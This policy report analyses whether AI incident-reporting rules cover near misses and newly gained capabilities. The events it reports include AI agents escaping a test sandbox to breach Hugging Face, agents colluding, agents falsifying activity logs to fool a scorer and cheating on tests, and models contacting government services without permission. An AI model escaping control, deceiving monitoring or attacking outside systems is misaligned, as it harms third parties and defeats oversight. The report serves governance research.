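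The rest of the press release makes this less certain. Its examples of harm or disruption include network activity in which an agent bypasses restrictions to interact with unauthorised systems, which is what happened here. The NSA also probably meant the press release as a summary, not a definition, but summaries often end up in contracts, company policies and bills. If a law required reports of incidents but made reporting near misses voluntary, the words "with real-world impacts" could determine whether the authority heard about the faulty gateway and the agent that used it.

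The press release also refers to the "user" where the guidance refers to the "operator", and these can be different people. A customer might ask an agent to enter a system that the company running the agent has placed off limits. If the agent obeys, it breaches the operator's limits but acts within the user's intent. This could count as a control incident under the guidance, at least if the customer was not acting as an adversary, but the press release's wording would exclude it.

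Suppose instead that the agent stops a little earlier. It notices the open gateway, records that it leads outside the permitted network and turns back. Neither wording makes this an incident, because the agent has compromised nothing. A cautious engineer would call it a near miss, because another copy of the agent might go through. A colleague could reply that the agent followed its instructions and the control worked. The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" does not settle the disagreement, because the answer depends on how often the agent would turn back if the company ran the test a thousand times, which nobody knows unless the company does so.

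### A trigger based on the developer's own claims

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) defines incidents by the developer's safety argument instead of the agent's behaviour. Before deploying a frontier system, a company would have to write a "national security case" arguing that the system does not threaten national security. Any event that "weakens a claim" in this argument would be an incident, and the company would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency would have the power to gather information about the incident and require all relevant developers to improve their security.

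This resembles the nuclear rule under which operators report a condition that their safety analysis did not cover. If the company's case had claimed that its agent could not leave a closed network, the visit to the clinic's login page would weaken that claim and require a report, even if the visit had no effect. A report would be due whether the agent acted on its own or followed a hidden command, so the proposal covers attacks and misuse that the federal definition of a control incident excludes. A bad test result could arguably qualify as well, because it can also weaken a claim.

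The main problem with this definition is that "weakens" sets no threshold. A new academic paper on jailbreaks very slightly weakens the claim that a model's safeguards will hold, and so does each failed attempt by a user to get around them, so companies could owe reports every day. They could also reduce the number of reports by making fewer and vaguer claims, unless the government set a standard for what a safety case must contain. Because companies would write safety cases only before deployment, an accident early in training might happen when there was no claim to weaken. The federal guidance, by contrast, covers training directly.

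The safety laboratory Apollo Research, which sets out the proposal in *All Governances Papers*, compares the problem to a company's handling of cyberattacks. If the definition of an incident is too narrow, the security team misses attacks, and if it is too wide, the team wastes time. If it is too complicated, attackers can do more damage while the team decides whether an event qualifies. Having to establish that an agent's action was "uninstructed" could cause this kind of delay.

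The table compares the federal and Apollo wordings with the part of SB 53 that can apply without an injury.

| Wording | Event required | How likely harm must be | How severe | Phases covered | Who judges first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, deception clause (binding) | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | The deception must demonstrate a materially increased risk | The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | All, except evaluations designed to elicit the deception | The developer |
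| Control incident (voluntary) | Uninstructed actions compromise the operator's limits | No harm need be likely | The actions must be "significant" | Development, evaluation and use | The developer, using its own criteria |
| Control near-miss (voluntary) | An occurrence that stops short of a control incident | A control incident must have been reasonably foreseeable or imminent | No separate threshold | Development, evaluation and use | The developer, using its own criteria |
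| National security case (proposal) | Any event that weakens a claim in the case | Depends on the claim | The claim must concern national security | Once the company has written the case | The developer, with an agency able to investigate |

### Proposals to change binding law

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief that the think tank GovAI published in September 2026, recommends that mandatory regimes cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Its author, Zaheed Kara, points out that several jurisdictions already had reporting rules, yet the public learned of that year's intrusions from independent researchers, government evaluators, the breached companies and the developers' own announcements.

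Kara also recommends independent investigations of "sufficiently serious incidents and near misses". On this view, a near miss can be serious even though it hurt nobody, so investigators would have to judge severity by what might have happened. Other recommendations would help people recognise incidents. Developers would have to preserve specified data, and agents would have to be easier to trace to the company responsible. Without these measures, a clinic that finds an intruder in its logs may not know that the intruder was an AI agent, or whom to tell.

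Legislators who followed this advice would have to choose which kind of near miss they meant, because nearly causing harm and nearly losing control are different events. If a clinic asked the hypothetical agent to update a prescription and a nurse caught the wrong dose it entered, a patient would have come close to harm, but the error would not be covered by a law that copied only the federal terms, because the agent stayed within its task. A law that covered only near misses of harm would not cover an attack by the agent on an abandoned server with nothing on it, because nobody would come close to injury. That attack would still be a control incident, and it is probably a better warning than the prescription error of what the agent might do next.

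The main argument against compulsory near-miss reporting, which worried EU and California legislators, is that a company would face penalties for misjudging something that did not happen. Courts regularly apply the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" to accidents, but usually after an injury and with the help of experience, and there is little experience with AI agents. A list of specific events, such as any unauthorised exit from a test network, would be easier to enforce, although it would soon need updating.

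California's government now favours wider reporting as well. In November 2026 the state's Government Operations Agency, after consulting outside experts and Cal OES, published recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom had requested. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would "expand safety incident reporting" and require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. The announcement does not specify whether "expand" means more kinds of event, more companies or more detail in each report. Only the legislature can remove the injury requirements from SB 53.

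The agency also wants the state to be able to order a model shut down immediately in an emergency. This power would make early reports more useful, because a shutdown prevents the most harm if it comes before anyone is hurt. But it would also give companies more to lose by reporting near misses. A developer that thinks a report could get its main product shut down has a strong reason to conclude that the event was not "significant" or the risk not "foreseeable". If California adopts both recommendations, it will need either precise wording or someone other than the developer to check these judgements.

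A week earlier, the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), which addresses the same law. Ziosi and colleagues argue that regulating before there is enough evidence may lock in bad rules, while waiting leaves people exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to collect the missing evidence, and want California to ensure that the government receives sufficient information on serious incidents. Their reasoning supports reporting near misses, which provide evidence without anyone being injured. Their language is more cautious, however. One of their examples of what governments will want is reports "when models cause serious harm within their borders", a harm-based trigger.

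Cal OES can designate federal standards that are equivalent to California's or stricter. The statute's text on Counsel Stack covers a guidance document that "imposes or states" such standards, and the word "states" suggests that voluntary guidance could be eligible. But the October guidance would be hard to designate, because its definitions are wider than California's in some respects and narrower in others. If thieves steal a model's weights and someone dies as a result, SB 53 requires a report. The theft is not a control incident under the federal definitions, because no agent acted without instructions. The federal definitions exclude a death that results from a model helping a terrorist build a weapon for a similar reason. Cal OES could hardly call the guidance equivalent unless the federal government also adopted a standard for attacks and misuse, as the White House task force may do.

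## Which of the AI intrusions of 2026 were reportable?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. California's emergency office decided that state law did not require a report. OpenAI told the European Commission about the break-in, and lawyers still disagree about whether it had to. The event easily fits the federal definition of a control incident, but the agencies published that definition three months later, and it is not binding.

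### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model did most of the hacking. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got out through unknown flaws in software that OpenAI ran for them, and got into Hugging Face using credentials they found online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems.

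The trouble began on 26 June, when agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of an internal server that supplied them with software. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' heavy use made the server fail. OpenAI took it offline, fixed some of the weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had reached the public internet by another route.

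The agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based on six days of work at OpenAI by two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The investigators counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. Many of these agents had impossible tasks and wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could cheat it. According to Dubach, Hugging Face's records show 17,613 actions over about four and a half days.

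Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, cut off access on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI discovered its own connection to the breach on 20 July, while investigating an alert about other activity inside its network. OpenAI (2026) published its first statement on 21 July and called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident".

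The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes, gained administrator-level access to part of its computing infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took data from private datasets, including a file from one user's account. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials but found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. There are no reports of anyone being hurt.

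### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A Cal OES spokesperson later told the news site Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The intrusions were plainly not reportable under three of SB 53's four clauses. The published accounts describe no theft of model weights. The agents did carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is one way a catastrophe can arise under the law, but the harm was far below the law's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI also lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but the clause on loss of control requires a death or bodily injury, regardless of how many companies the agents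 break into.

Lawmakers were unhappy with this result. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Scott Wiener, the law's author, told the broadcaster KQED in July that SB 53 was still strong, but later said that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion. Wiener is probably right, because that bill listed both autonomous behaviour and critical failures of control. But OpenAI would still have had to judge whether the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Mission Local reports that OpenAI has since called for a stronger SB 53. On 18 September Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

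KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law did not apply because SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This is too broad, since the exclusion applies only to the deception clause, and ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception.

### The falsified logs

METR found that some agents had falsified their own activity logs. They had developed a way to make a log show one command when a different one had run, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of it. All the cases METR noticed were small trials, such as replacing one harmless word of output with another. METR could not rule out larger falsifications, which would have been harder to detect.

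SB 53's deception clause applies only when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. A faked log is clearly a deceptive technique, but it is less clear that the agents used it against OpenAI. In every case METR saw in which the agents explained their tampering, their stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not a person. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating.

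The agents were probably attacking OpenAI's monitoring, although one could argue that they were only cheating on a test, which is dishonest but leaves the monitoring alone. The scorer and the logs both belonged to OpenAI, and the agents were trying to defeat a check that they thought OpenAI would run on their conduct. A falsified log would also mislead a human investigator, whatever the agents' motive. OpenAI had never set up that check, but the clause does not seem to require that the deception succeed.

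The agents also forged credentials to gain administrator rights on OpenAI's server. If fooling a scorer counts as deceiving the developer, fooling a login system may count too. Many ordinary break-ins by a model would then be "deceptive", and legislators probably meant something narrower.

The last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest, and it can be read in two ways. The wider reading covers everything the agents were doing when they falsified the logs. Hundreds of them were cooperating in a cyberattack that no human had ordered. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on a single server process to having administrative access across several of Hugging Face's computing clusters. SB 53 names both autonomous cyberattacks and evading a developer's control as routes to catastrophe. OpenAI acknowledged that the incident implied that hacking abilities seen in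 tests "do apply in real-world settings". One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot".

On the narrower reading, the deception itself has to demonstrate the risk. Replacing a word in a log is almost no evidence of whether 50 people could die, and the agents did not need falsified logs to break into Hugging Face. A company could add that the model was a research prototype that has since been locked away, and that it ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's products. OpenAI reports that its production safeguards would have flagged the activity as unsafe.

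The narrower reading fits the wording slightly better, because "in a manner that demonstrates" describes how the model deceives. But the deception here involved hundreds of agents sharing a tool for falsifying records, which is more worrying than one faked word. The phrase does not settle whether the incident was reportable, and a company could reasonably have filed a report to be safe. Under the July 2025 draft of SB 53, which had no such condition, OpenAI would have had much less room to decide against reporting.

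Cal OES may not have considered any of this. METR published its findings on 26 August, 16 days after the hearing, and the spokesperson's later statement, as Mission Local quotes it, concerns cybersecurity incidents, which the deception clause is not about. OpenAI was in a better position to apply the clause, because METR's investigators had been working on its premises since 29 July and gave it private drafts of their findings.

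LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded that it "seems far from clear" whether the breach would have triggered the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

### What OpenAI told the European Commission

On 31 July, Foo (2026) reported for Reuters that OpenAI and Anthropic had told Commission officials about incidents "bilaterally before they become public". Anthropic had announced the day before that some of its models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests.

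The documents from OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have been voluntary notices, not formal reports under Article 55 of the AI Act. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, describes them as voluntarily disclosed. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies requests for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

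Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had a duty to report (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Bastians and Herbosch consider the incident reportable. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points to two obstacles: Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market, and the duty in Article 55(1)(c) relates to market access. The research model that did most of the hacking was never going to reach the market.

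GPT-5.6, however, was a commercial product. Agents running on it executed code in one Hugging Face server process and copied rows from private datasets. The reporting duty might apply to that model, but it would then cover only a small part of the intrusion. OpenAI could also argue that the copy it tested, without the usual safeguards, was not the product it sells. The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A test whose agents have reached the internet could fit that description, although legislators were presumably thinking of planned trials.

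Even if the Act applied, the event would have had to produce one of the four outcomes that make an incident serious:

- No death or injury has come to light.
- Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, so the disruption was not irreversible, and its platform may not count as critical infrastructure anyway.
- The private files that OpenAI identifies were largely material for testing AI models. An infringement of fundamental rights would be easier to argue if the agents had taken many people's personal data.
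- The cost of rebuilding might amount to serious harm to property, but the European Commission's draft guidance has physical repairs mainly in mind.

The best argument for a duty to report is the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July and disclosed it publicly on 21 July, so a notice sent before the disclosure would have met the deadline.

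The OECD's definition is easier to satisfy because an ordinary incident need not be serious or irreversible. Its automated news monitor classed the event as an incident on the grounds that a malfunction had "directly led to a cyberattack" on Hugging Face's infrastructure. However, the entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), is machine-generated, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as an official view.

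OpenAI's handling of two other events doesn't show a consistent threshold for reporting. In May its agents infiltrated RubyGems, a site that distributes software written in the Ruby programming language. The site's operator suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). In September a Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report about the intrusion. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which carried the statement, adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

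Yet OpenAI did file an incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring to exchange messages. This seems to have been a smaller event than the RubyGems intrusion. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission would not say when it received the report, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI sent it "without undue delay", as Article 55 requires.

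### The federal wording

Under the definition that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October, the Hugging Face intrusion was a control incident because the agents compromised the limits that OpenAI had set and the result was significant. OpenAI's instruction to hack does not change this, since it covered only the practice targets in the test, not another company. METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their tasks.

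The falsified logs could qualify separately, because the definition covers actions that compromise human oversight measures, without anyone having to show an increased risk of catastrophe. The agencies would probably still want something more significant than a few test words, but they might well regard a shared method of falsifying logs as significant.

The federal wording would also have covered events that happened before anyone outside OpenAI was affected. The takeover of the internal server on 26 June was very likely a control incident. On 8 May, an agent with no internet access had tried and failed to break through the same server to fetch files for a spreadsheet task, which looks like a control near-miss, if not an incident. But these events would have been reportable only if someone had recognised them. The staff who investigated the alert on 27 June saw agents using the server as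 a message board and let the test continue. OpenAI now concedes that, in hindsight, some signals could have prompted an earlier response.

### Anthropic's October disclosures

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions by its models, two of which involved American public authorities. In the first, a model was meant to practise on a copy of a government form. When the copy did not load, the model used the State Department's real online form and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Hoefer reports that the department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. In the second, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide in July.

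SB 53 did not require a report of either. Nobody was injured, and the deception clause did not apply because the false tip went to the police, not to Anthropic. If officers had acted on the tip and somebody had been injured during an arrest, Anthropic would have had to consider the loss-of-control clause.

The two events also don't seem to have been serious incidents under the EU AI Act. Both took place in the United States, and neither produced an outcome that the Act lists. A false accusation against a named person could affect that person's rights, but one tip would fall far short of the large-scale interference described in the European Commission's draft guidance.

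Both events probably fit the federal definition, since nobody had told the models to contact a live government service. The visa case fits more clearly because the model repeatedly left a practice environment. In the police case, a company might argue that sending a single web form was not "significant". The visa case is the more doubtful one under the NSA's press release, which uses the phrase "real-world impacts", because the department never processed the applications.

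### Legal duties and voluntary disclosure

The table applies the three definitions to these events and to the related intrusions of 2026. The federal column shows whether each event would have been reportable if the October guidance had already existed.

| Event | Reportable under SB 53? | Serious incident under the EU AI Act? | Federal control incident? | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
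| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face (July) | No, according to Cal OES; arguable under the deception clause | Disputed; OpenAI appears to have given voluntary notice | Yes | Announcements by Hugging Face and then OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agents infiltrate RubyGems (May) | Probably not | Unclear; OpenAI had filed no formal report by September | Very likely | OpenAI confirmed its agents' role in September |
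| OpenAI's agents take over a German wiki (spring) | Probably not | Unclear; OpenAI filed an incident report | Very likely | Reporting by Reuters |
| Anthropic's models hack three companies (disclosed in July) | Probably not | Disputed; Anthropic informed the Commission | Very likely | Anthropic's announcement |
| Anthropic's model files 20 visa applications (May and August) | No | Very unlikely | Likely | Anthropic's announcement |
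| Anthropic's model sends a false police tip (July) | No | Very unlikely | Probably, if "significant" | Anthropic's announcement |

No fact in these accounts clearly became public because a law on AI incidents required a company to disclose it. The closest case is OpenAI's report on the German wiki, which went to the Commission. The Commission has confirmed that the report exists but has not published it, and the public learned of the takeover from Reuters. Answers to the AI Office's requests for information also go to the regulator, and SB 53 reports would have gone to Cal OES, not to the public.

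Hugging Face reported the breach to law enforcement, according to The National (2026), and an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had also been in contact with the authorities. Hugging Face may have had to give notice under data-breach laws, but those laws apply to the company that loses the data, not to the developer whose agents took it.

The most useful details came from OpenAI's technical report and METR's investigation. Both were voluntary, so OpenAI had a large say in what outsiders could examine. It limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May, and it could redact non-public information. METR reports that, except where its text indicates otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. But METR had also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. That ruled out assessing the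 27 June decision to let the test continue, which the public knows about because OpenAI chose to publish it.

OpenAI has said the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour during training, evaluation or deployment, according to a Reuters report cited by PYMNTS.

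## Which definitions would reveal a newly acquired capability before it harms anyone?

Most incident definitions require something to have happened, so they don't cover a capability that a system has never used. Definitions that include near misses cover it only after its first use, which may already be an attack. Only a definition that a condition can trigger, such as the American nuclear rule on unanalysed conditions, covers an unused capability. Even then, nobody can report the capability until somebody finds it. The EU's code of practice contains a duty that a condition can trigger, but companies fulfil it by updating a document about the model, not by reporting an incident.

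### What it means to have an ability

Philosophers call a capability a disposition, a property defined by what a thing would do under certain conditions. A glass in a cupboard is fragile because it would break if someone dropped it, even if nobody ever does. Likewise, an agent may be able to break into a server but never have tried, so its logs would contain no trace of the ability.

A claim about a disposition is incomplete until it specifies the conditions, and with AI the conditions can change the answer completely. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, score hacking ability with a common measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, then

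pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. Suppose an agent solves a task in 3 of 12 attempts. Its pass@1 is 25%. There are 495 ways to choose four of the attempts, and 126 of them contain no success, so its pass@4 is about 75%. The same agent usually fails if it has one attempt and usually succeeds if it has four.

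The right number of attempts to allow depends on the target. A login page may lock an account after a few failures, whereas an attacker can test a copied program on their own computer as often as they like. A law that required a report when a model "can" break into servers would need to state how many attempts, which tools and how much stored experience to allow, or each company would set its own limits.

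### Abilities gained after release

Systems can gain hacking ability after release at little cost. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues took an open model that anyone could download, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, and asked how far an attacker could improve it with eight hours on one high-end chip and no outside help. They tried five methods:

- making more attempts;
- allowing more steps in each attempt;
- letting the agent rewrite its instructions after a failure;
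- retraining the model on its own successful solutions;
- letting the agent redesign its workflow.

The study used 54 hacking puzzles for practice and 36 others for the final test. Within the eight-hour budget, the agent's score on the final test could rise by more than 40% relative to its starting score. The puzzles came from a competition for high-school students, so this doesn't show that the agent became a serious threat. The figure also doesn't isolate learning, since the first three methods only put more effort into each attack.

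The same paper compares how developers and government institutes tested leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The testers repeated each task several times, but none retrained the model or let it revise its own instructions or workflow. They therefore measured what the model could do at the time of the test, not what it could do after such changes.

*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a hacking agent to separate the effect of learning from that of extra attempts. One version stayed unchanged and had 16 attempts at each target. The other had at most 16, but after failures it diagnosed what had gone wrong and rewrote its own strategy, its rules for using the computer, the way it filtered what it read and its library of skills. The underlying model's weights never changed. Across four open models and three sets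 of hacking tasks, the self-revising version solved 13.6 percentage points more tasks on average, with gains ranging from 5 to 39 points. The unchanged agent gained only 1.4 points between its fourth and sixteenth attempts, so more attempts alone would not have closed the gap.

One of the challenges had been solved by only 4.1% of 1,096 human teams. The original agent used up its budget on approaches that failed, but by the third round of revisions, the revised agent solved the challenge in 18 steps.

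Each agent in this experiment revised itself for a single target and got a clear signal when it succeeded, so the results don't show that the new skill would carry over to other targets. Storing experience doesn't reliably help. In 10 of 16 comparisons, a competing method that saved written lessons solved fewer tasks than 16 plain attempts did.

Further training can have a similar effect. In *Feyospace-v1* (2026), additional training on examples of software attacks raised an open model's coverage from 12.96% to 19.05% in tests of turning a flaw into a working attack. Memory can also change what an agent tends to do. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents with no memories, neutral memories or memories of biased preferences. The biased memories made tool use worse in every model tested, even when they were a small fraction of those the agent retrieved. This change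 in propensity matters because an ability becomes more dangerous if the agent also becomes more inclined to use it.

Sometimes a model has a capability before anyone discovers it. Matias and Zhang (2026) describe an example in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that AI models already available to the public could power a worm (a program that spreads by itself from one device to the next) that could adapt its strategy as it spread.

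All of these were research projects, not commercial products that learned from their customers. They show that a released system can gain or turn out to have a dangerous ability, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. It may become more common, because *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) reports that capability gains increasingly come from combining models with tools and environments. A company can change a tool or a memory much more easily than it can train a new model.

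### A coding agent in six stages

A second hypothetical agent writes and repairs software for customers. Its maker has signed the EU code of practice and trained the underlying model, which is powerful enough to fall under both SB 53 and the EU's rules on systemic risk. Before release, testers found that the agent could spot software flaws but could almost never turn one into a working attack (an exploit). The maker's written risk assessment relies on that result. Some months after release, the maker gives the agent a lasting memory, in which the agent keeps notes on what has worked.

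1. **Unused ability.** With the help of its notes, the agent can now find flaws in unfamiliar software and exploit them. It has not done so, and nobody knows that it can.
2. **Harmless use.** An online shop asks the agent to check its website for weaknesses and prove any that it finds. The agent writes a working exploit, tries it on the shop's test copy and repairs the flaw.
3. **Internal test.** The maker's testers copy the agent, including its memory, and tell it to break into a practice server. It succeeds and stays within the exercise.
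4. **Blocked intrusion.** A customer's program needs a file from a firm that runs ambulance-dispatch software. The firm's server refuses access, and the agent attacks it on its own initiative. The maker's network filter blocks the attack.
5. **Intrusion without damage.** A week later the filter is offline for maintenance. The agent attacks again, gets in, copies the file and leaves everything else as it was.
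6. **Injury.** On a third visit the agent crashes the server. An ambulance arrives late, and a patient suffers a permanent injury.

The table shows whether a report would be due at each stage if nobody had reported anything earlier. Only the EU and California columns describe binding law for AI companies. The other four show whether a report would be due if the law applied each wording to the agent's maker.

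| Stage | EU serious incident | SB 53, deception clause | OECD AI hazard | Federal control near-miss | US device malfunction | US nuclear condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unused ability | No | No | Arguable | No | No | Only once somebody finds it |
| 2. Harmless use | No | No | Probably | No | Probably not | Yes, if the maker learns of it |
| 3. Internal test | No | No | Probably | No | Probably not | Yes |
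| 4. Blocked intrusion | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Intrusion without damage | Probably not | No | Yes, unless it is already an incident | Already a control incident | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Injury | Yes | No, but another clause probably applies | Already an incident | Already a control incident | Yes | Yes |

Whether the OECD definition covers the first stage depends on whether an unused ability counts as a "circumstance" that could plausibly lead to harm. There is a good case that it does, because customers are using the coding agent, it has access to their systems, and it can now attack other people's. But a sceptic could say that almost any capable system could plausibly lead to harm in some way, so "circumstance" must mean something more specific than being good at a task. By the third stage the maker has a test result, which makes it easier to argue that harm is plausible.

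In the device column, the dispute is over whether the agent has malfunctioned. At the second and third stages, it did what people asked. A lawyer might argue that the agent does not match its specification, because the maker described one that could not write exploits. Most engineers would probably call this better performance than expected, not a malfunction. The attack at the fourth stage is a clear malfunction, like the first agent's attack on the clinic.

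Under the federal guidance, the blocked attack might count as a control incident because the agent broke an implicit limit, or only as a near-miss because the filter stopped the attack.

At the fifth stage, the agent caused none of the four outcomes in the EU definition, assuming the file contained no personal data. The maker might still have to report the incident under the code of practice's rule on serious cybersecurity breaches. It is debatable whether copying one harmless file is "serious", although the target's role in emergency care would count in favour of reporting.

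The entries for SB 53 assume that the agent never deceives its maker. If it had disguised its traffic to get past the filter, the deception clause might apply at the fifth stage, provided that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The clause covers little, because a coding agent can progress from a harmless assistant to one that breaks into an emergency service without deceiving its maker.

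### Abilities used on request

In the table, the federal definitions do not cover the new ability at the second and third stages, when the agent uses it on somebody's instructions. They would not cover any of the measured gains described above either, because the researchers told their agents to hack.

This gap could matter a good deal. A new hacking ability may well appear first in legitimate security work, because that is where people ask for it. The shop's owner has no reason to complain, and may not realise that the agent has done something its maker thought it could not do. Someone who does realise it may be a criminal, and NIST, NSA and CISA also exclude actions that an adversary directs.

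The agencies had a sensible reason for this exclusion, since an agent that attacks a stranger on its own initiative needs a different remedy from one that follows a thief's instructions. The separate process the White House is designing may cover some of the crimes, but probably not the shop's security check.

A trigger modelled on the nuclear rule would work better, because it would apply regardless of who gave the instruction. The second and third stages would both qualify. Deleting the word "uninstructed" would not solve the problem, because every authorised security test that technically crossed a limit might then count.

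### Finding a condition

The table also suggests that only a condition trigger covers the first three stages. The nuclear rule covers them, and the OECD's definition of a hazard probably does too. The dangerous-capability clause that legislators cut from SB 53 would have a similar effect, and Apollo Research's proposal arguably would too, but neither is law.

Any such trigger depends on running the right test. If the coding agent's maker tests a fresh copy with an empty memory, it will get the same reassuring result as before release. It needs to test a copy with the accumulated notes, and different customers' agents may have learned different things. Some of those notes will contain customers' private code, which the maker may have promised not to copy. Sidhu and colleagues add that the memory systems in today's agents may not keep good enough records for investigators to trace what happened.

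Finding a new capability doesn't always require a formal test. At the second stage, the agent's logs contain a working exploit, which the maker could find by reviewing ordinary use. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose something comparable for harms that build up gradually across many users, such as psychological harm from chatbots. They borrow the idea from finance, where a bank tracks fraud losses against a baseline and escalates when losses exceed a set tolerance. A regulator could adapt this to capabilities by asking companies to track how often their agents produce working exploits, for any purpose, and to report a sudden rise. This could detect a capability that had so far done only good, but not one that no agent had used.

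The person who finds the ability must also have a duty to report it, or at least a channel for doing so. The Toronto researchers measured a dangerous ability and published their findings, but they had not developed the models. Under SB 53 the public can report critical safety incidents to Cal OES, but a laboratory demonstration that hurts nobody does not count as one. The law encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below its computing threshold, which probably include many of the models that people can run on their own machines.

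Gomez and colleagues would require a report before any harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can observe both the danger and the resulting harm. They cite the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report a single case of smallpox. The coding agent's unused ability meets the last of these conditions and perhaps the first, but it is hard to show that severe harm is likely when the agent has never attacked anyone. Their list of matters for immediate escalation consists of help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights and loss of the developer's control, all of which are events rather than abilities. Their argument therefore supports reporting the blocked attack more strongly than reporting the ability alone. The best argument for reporting the ability alone is that its first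 use might be catastrophic, which is plausible for some abilities, such as designing a pathogen, but much less so for most others.

Companies sometimes disclose a dangerous ability when nothing has gone wrong. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest rating in the company's safety framework. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), an article for the campaign group ControlAI, describes the announcement and cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had since dismantled the team responsible for such assessments. If that is right, the case shows that companies can use a capability threshold as a trigger for disclosure, but that a voluntary threshold depends on the company keeping staff to check it.

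### Reports on changes to a model

Existing rules also make companies tell authorities or the public about a model even when there has been no incident. The most useful of these for revealing a newly acquired capability is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the EU code that the coding agent's maker has signed. Before releasing a model, signatories must give the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. They must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined".

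The code lists a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances (the tools and access available to it) as one ground for updating the report. It gives further training, additional tools and more computing power at the time of use as examples of causes. Other grounds include a change in how companies build the model into AI systems, and near misses involving the model or a similar one. None of these requires a new release, so learning alone could oblige a company to update its report.

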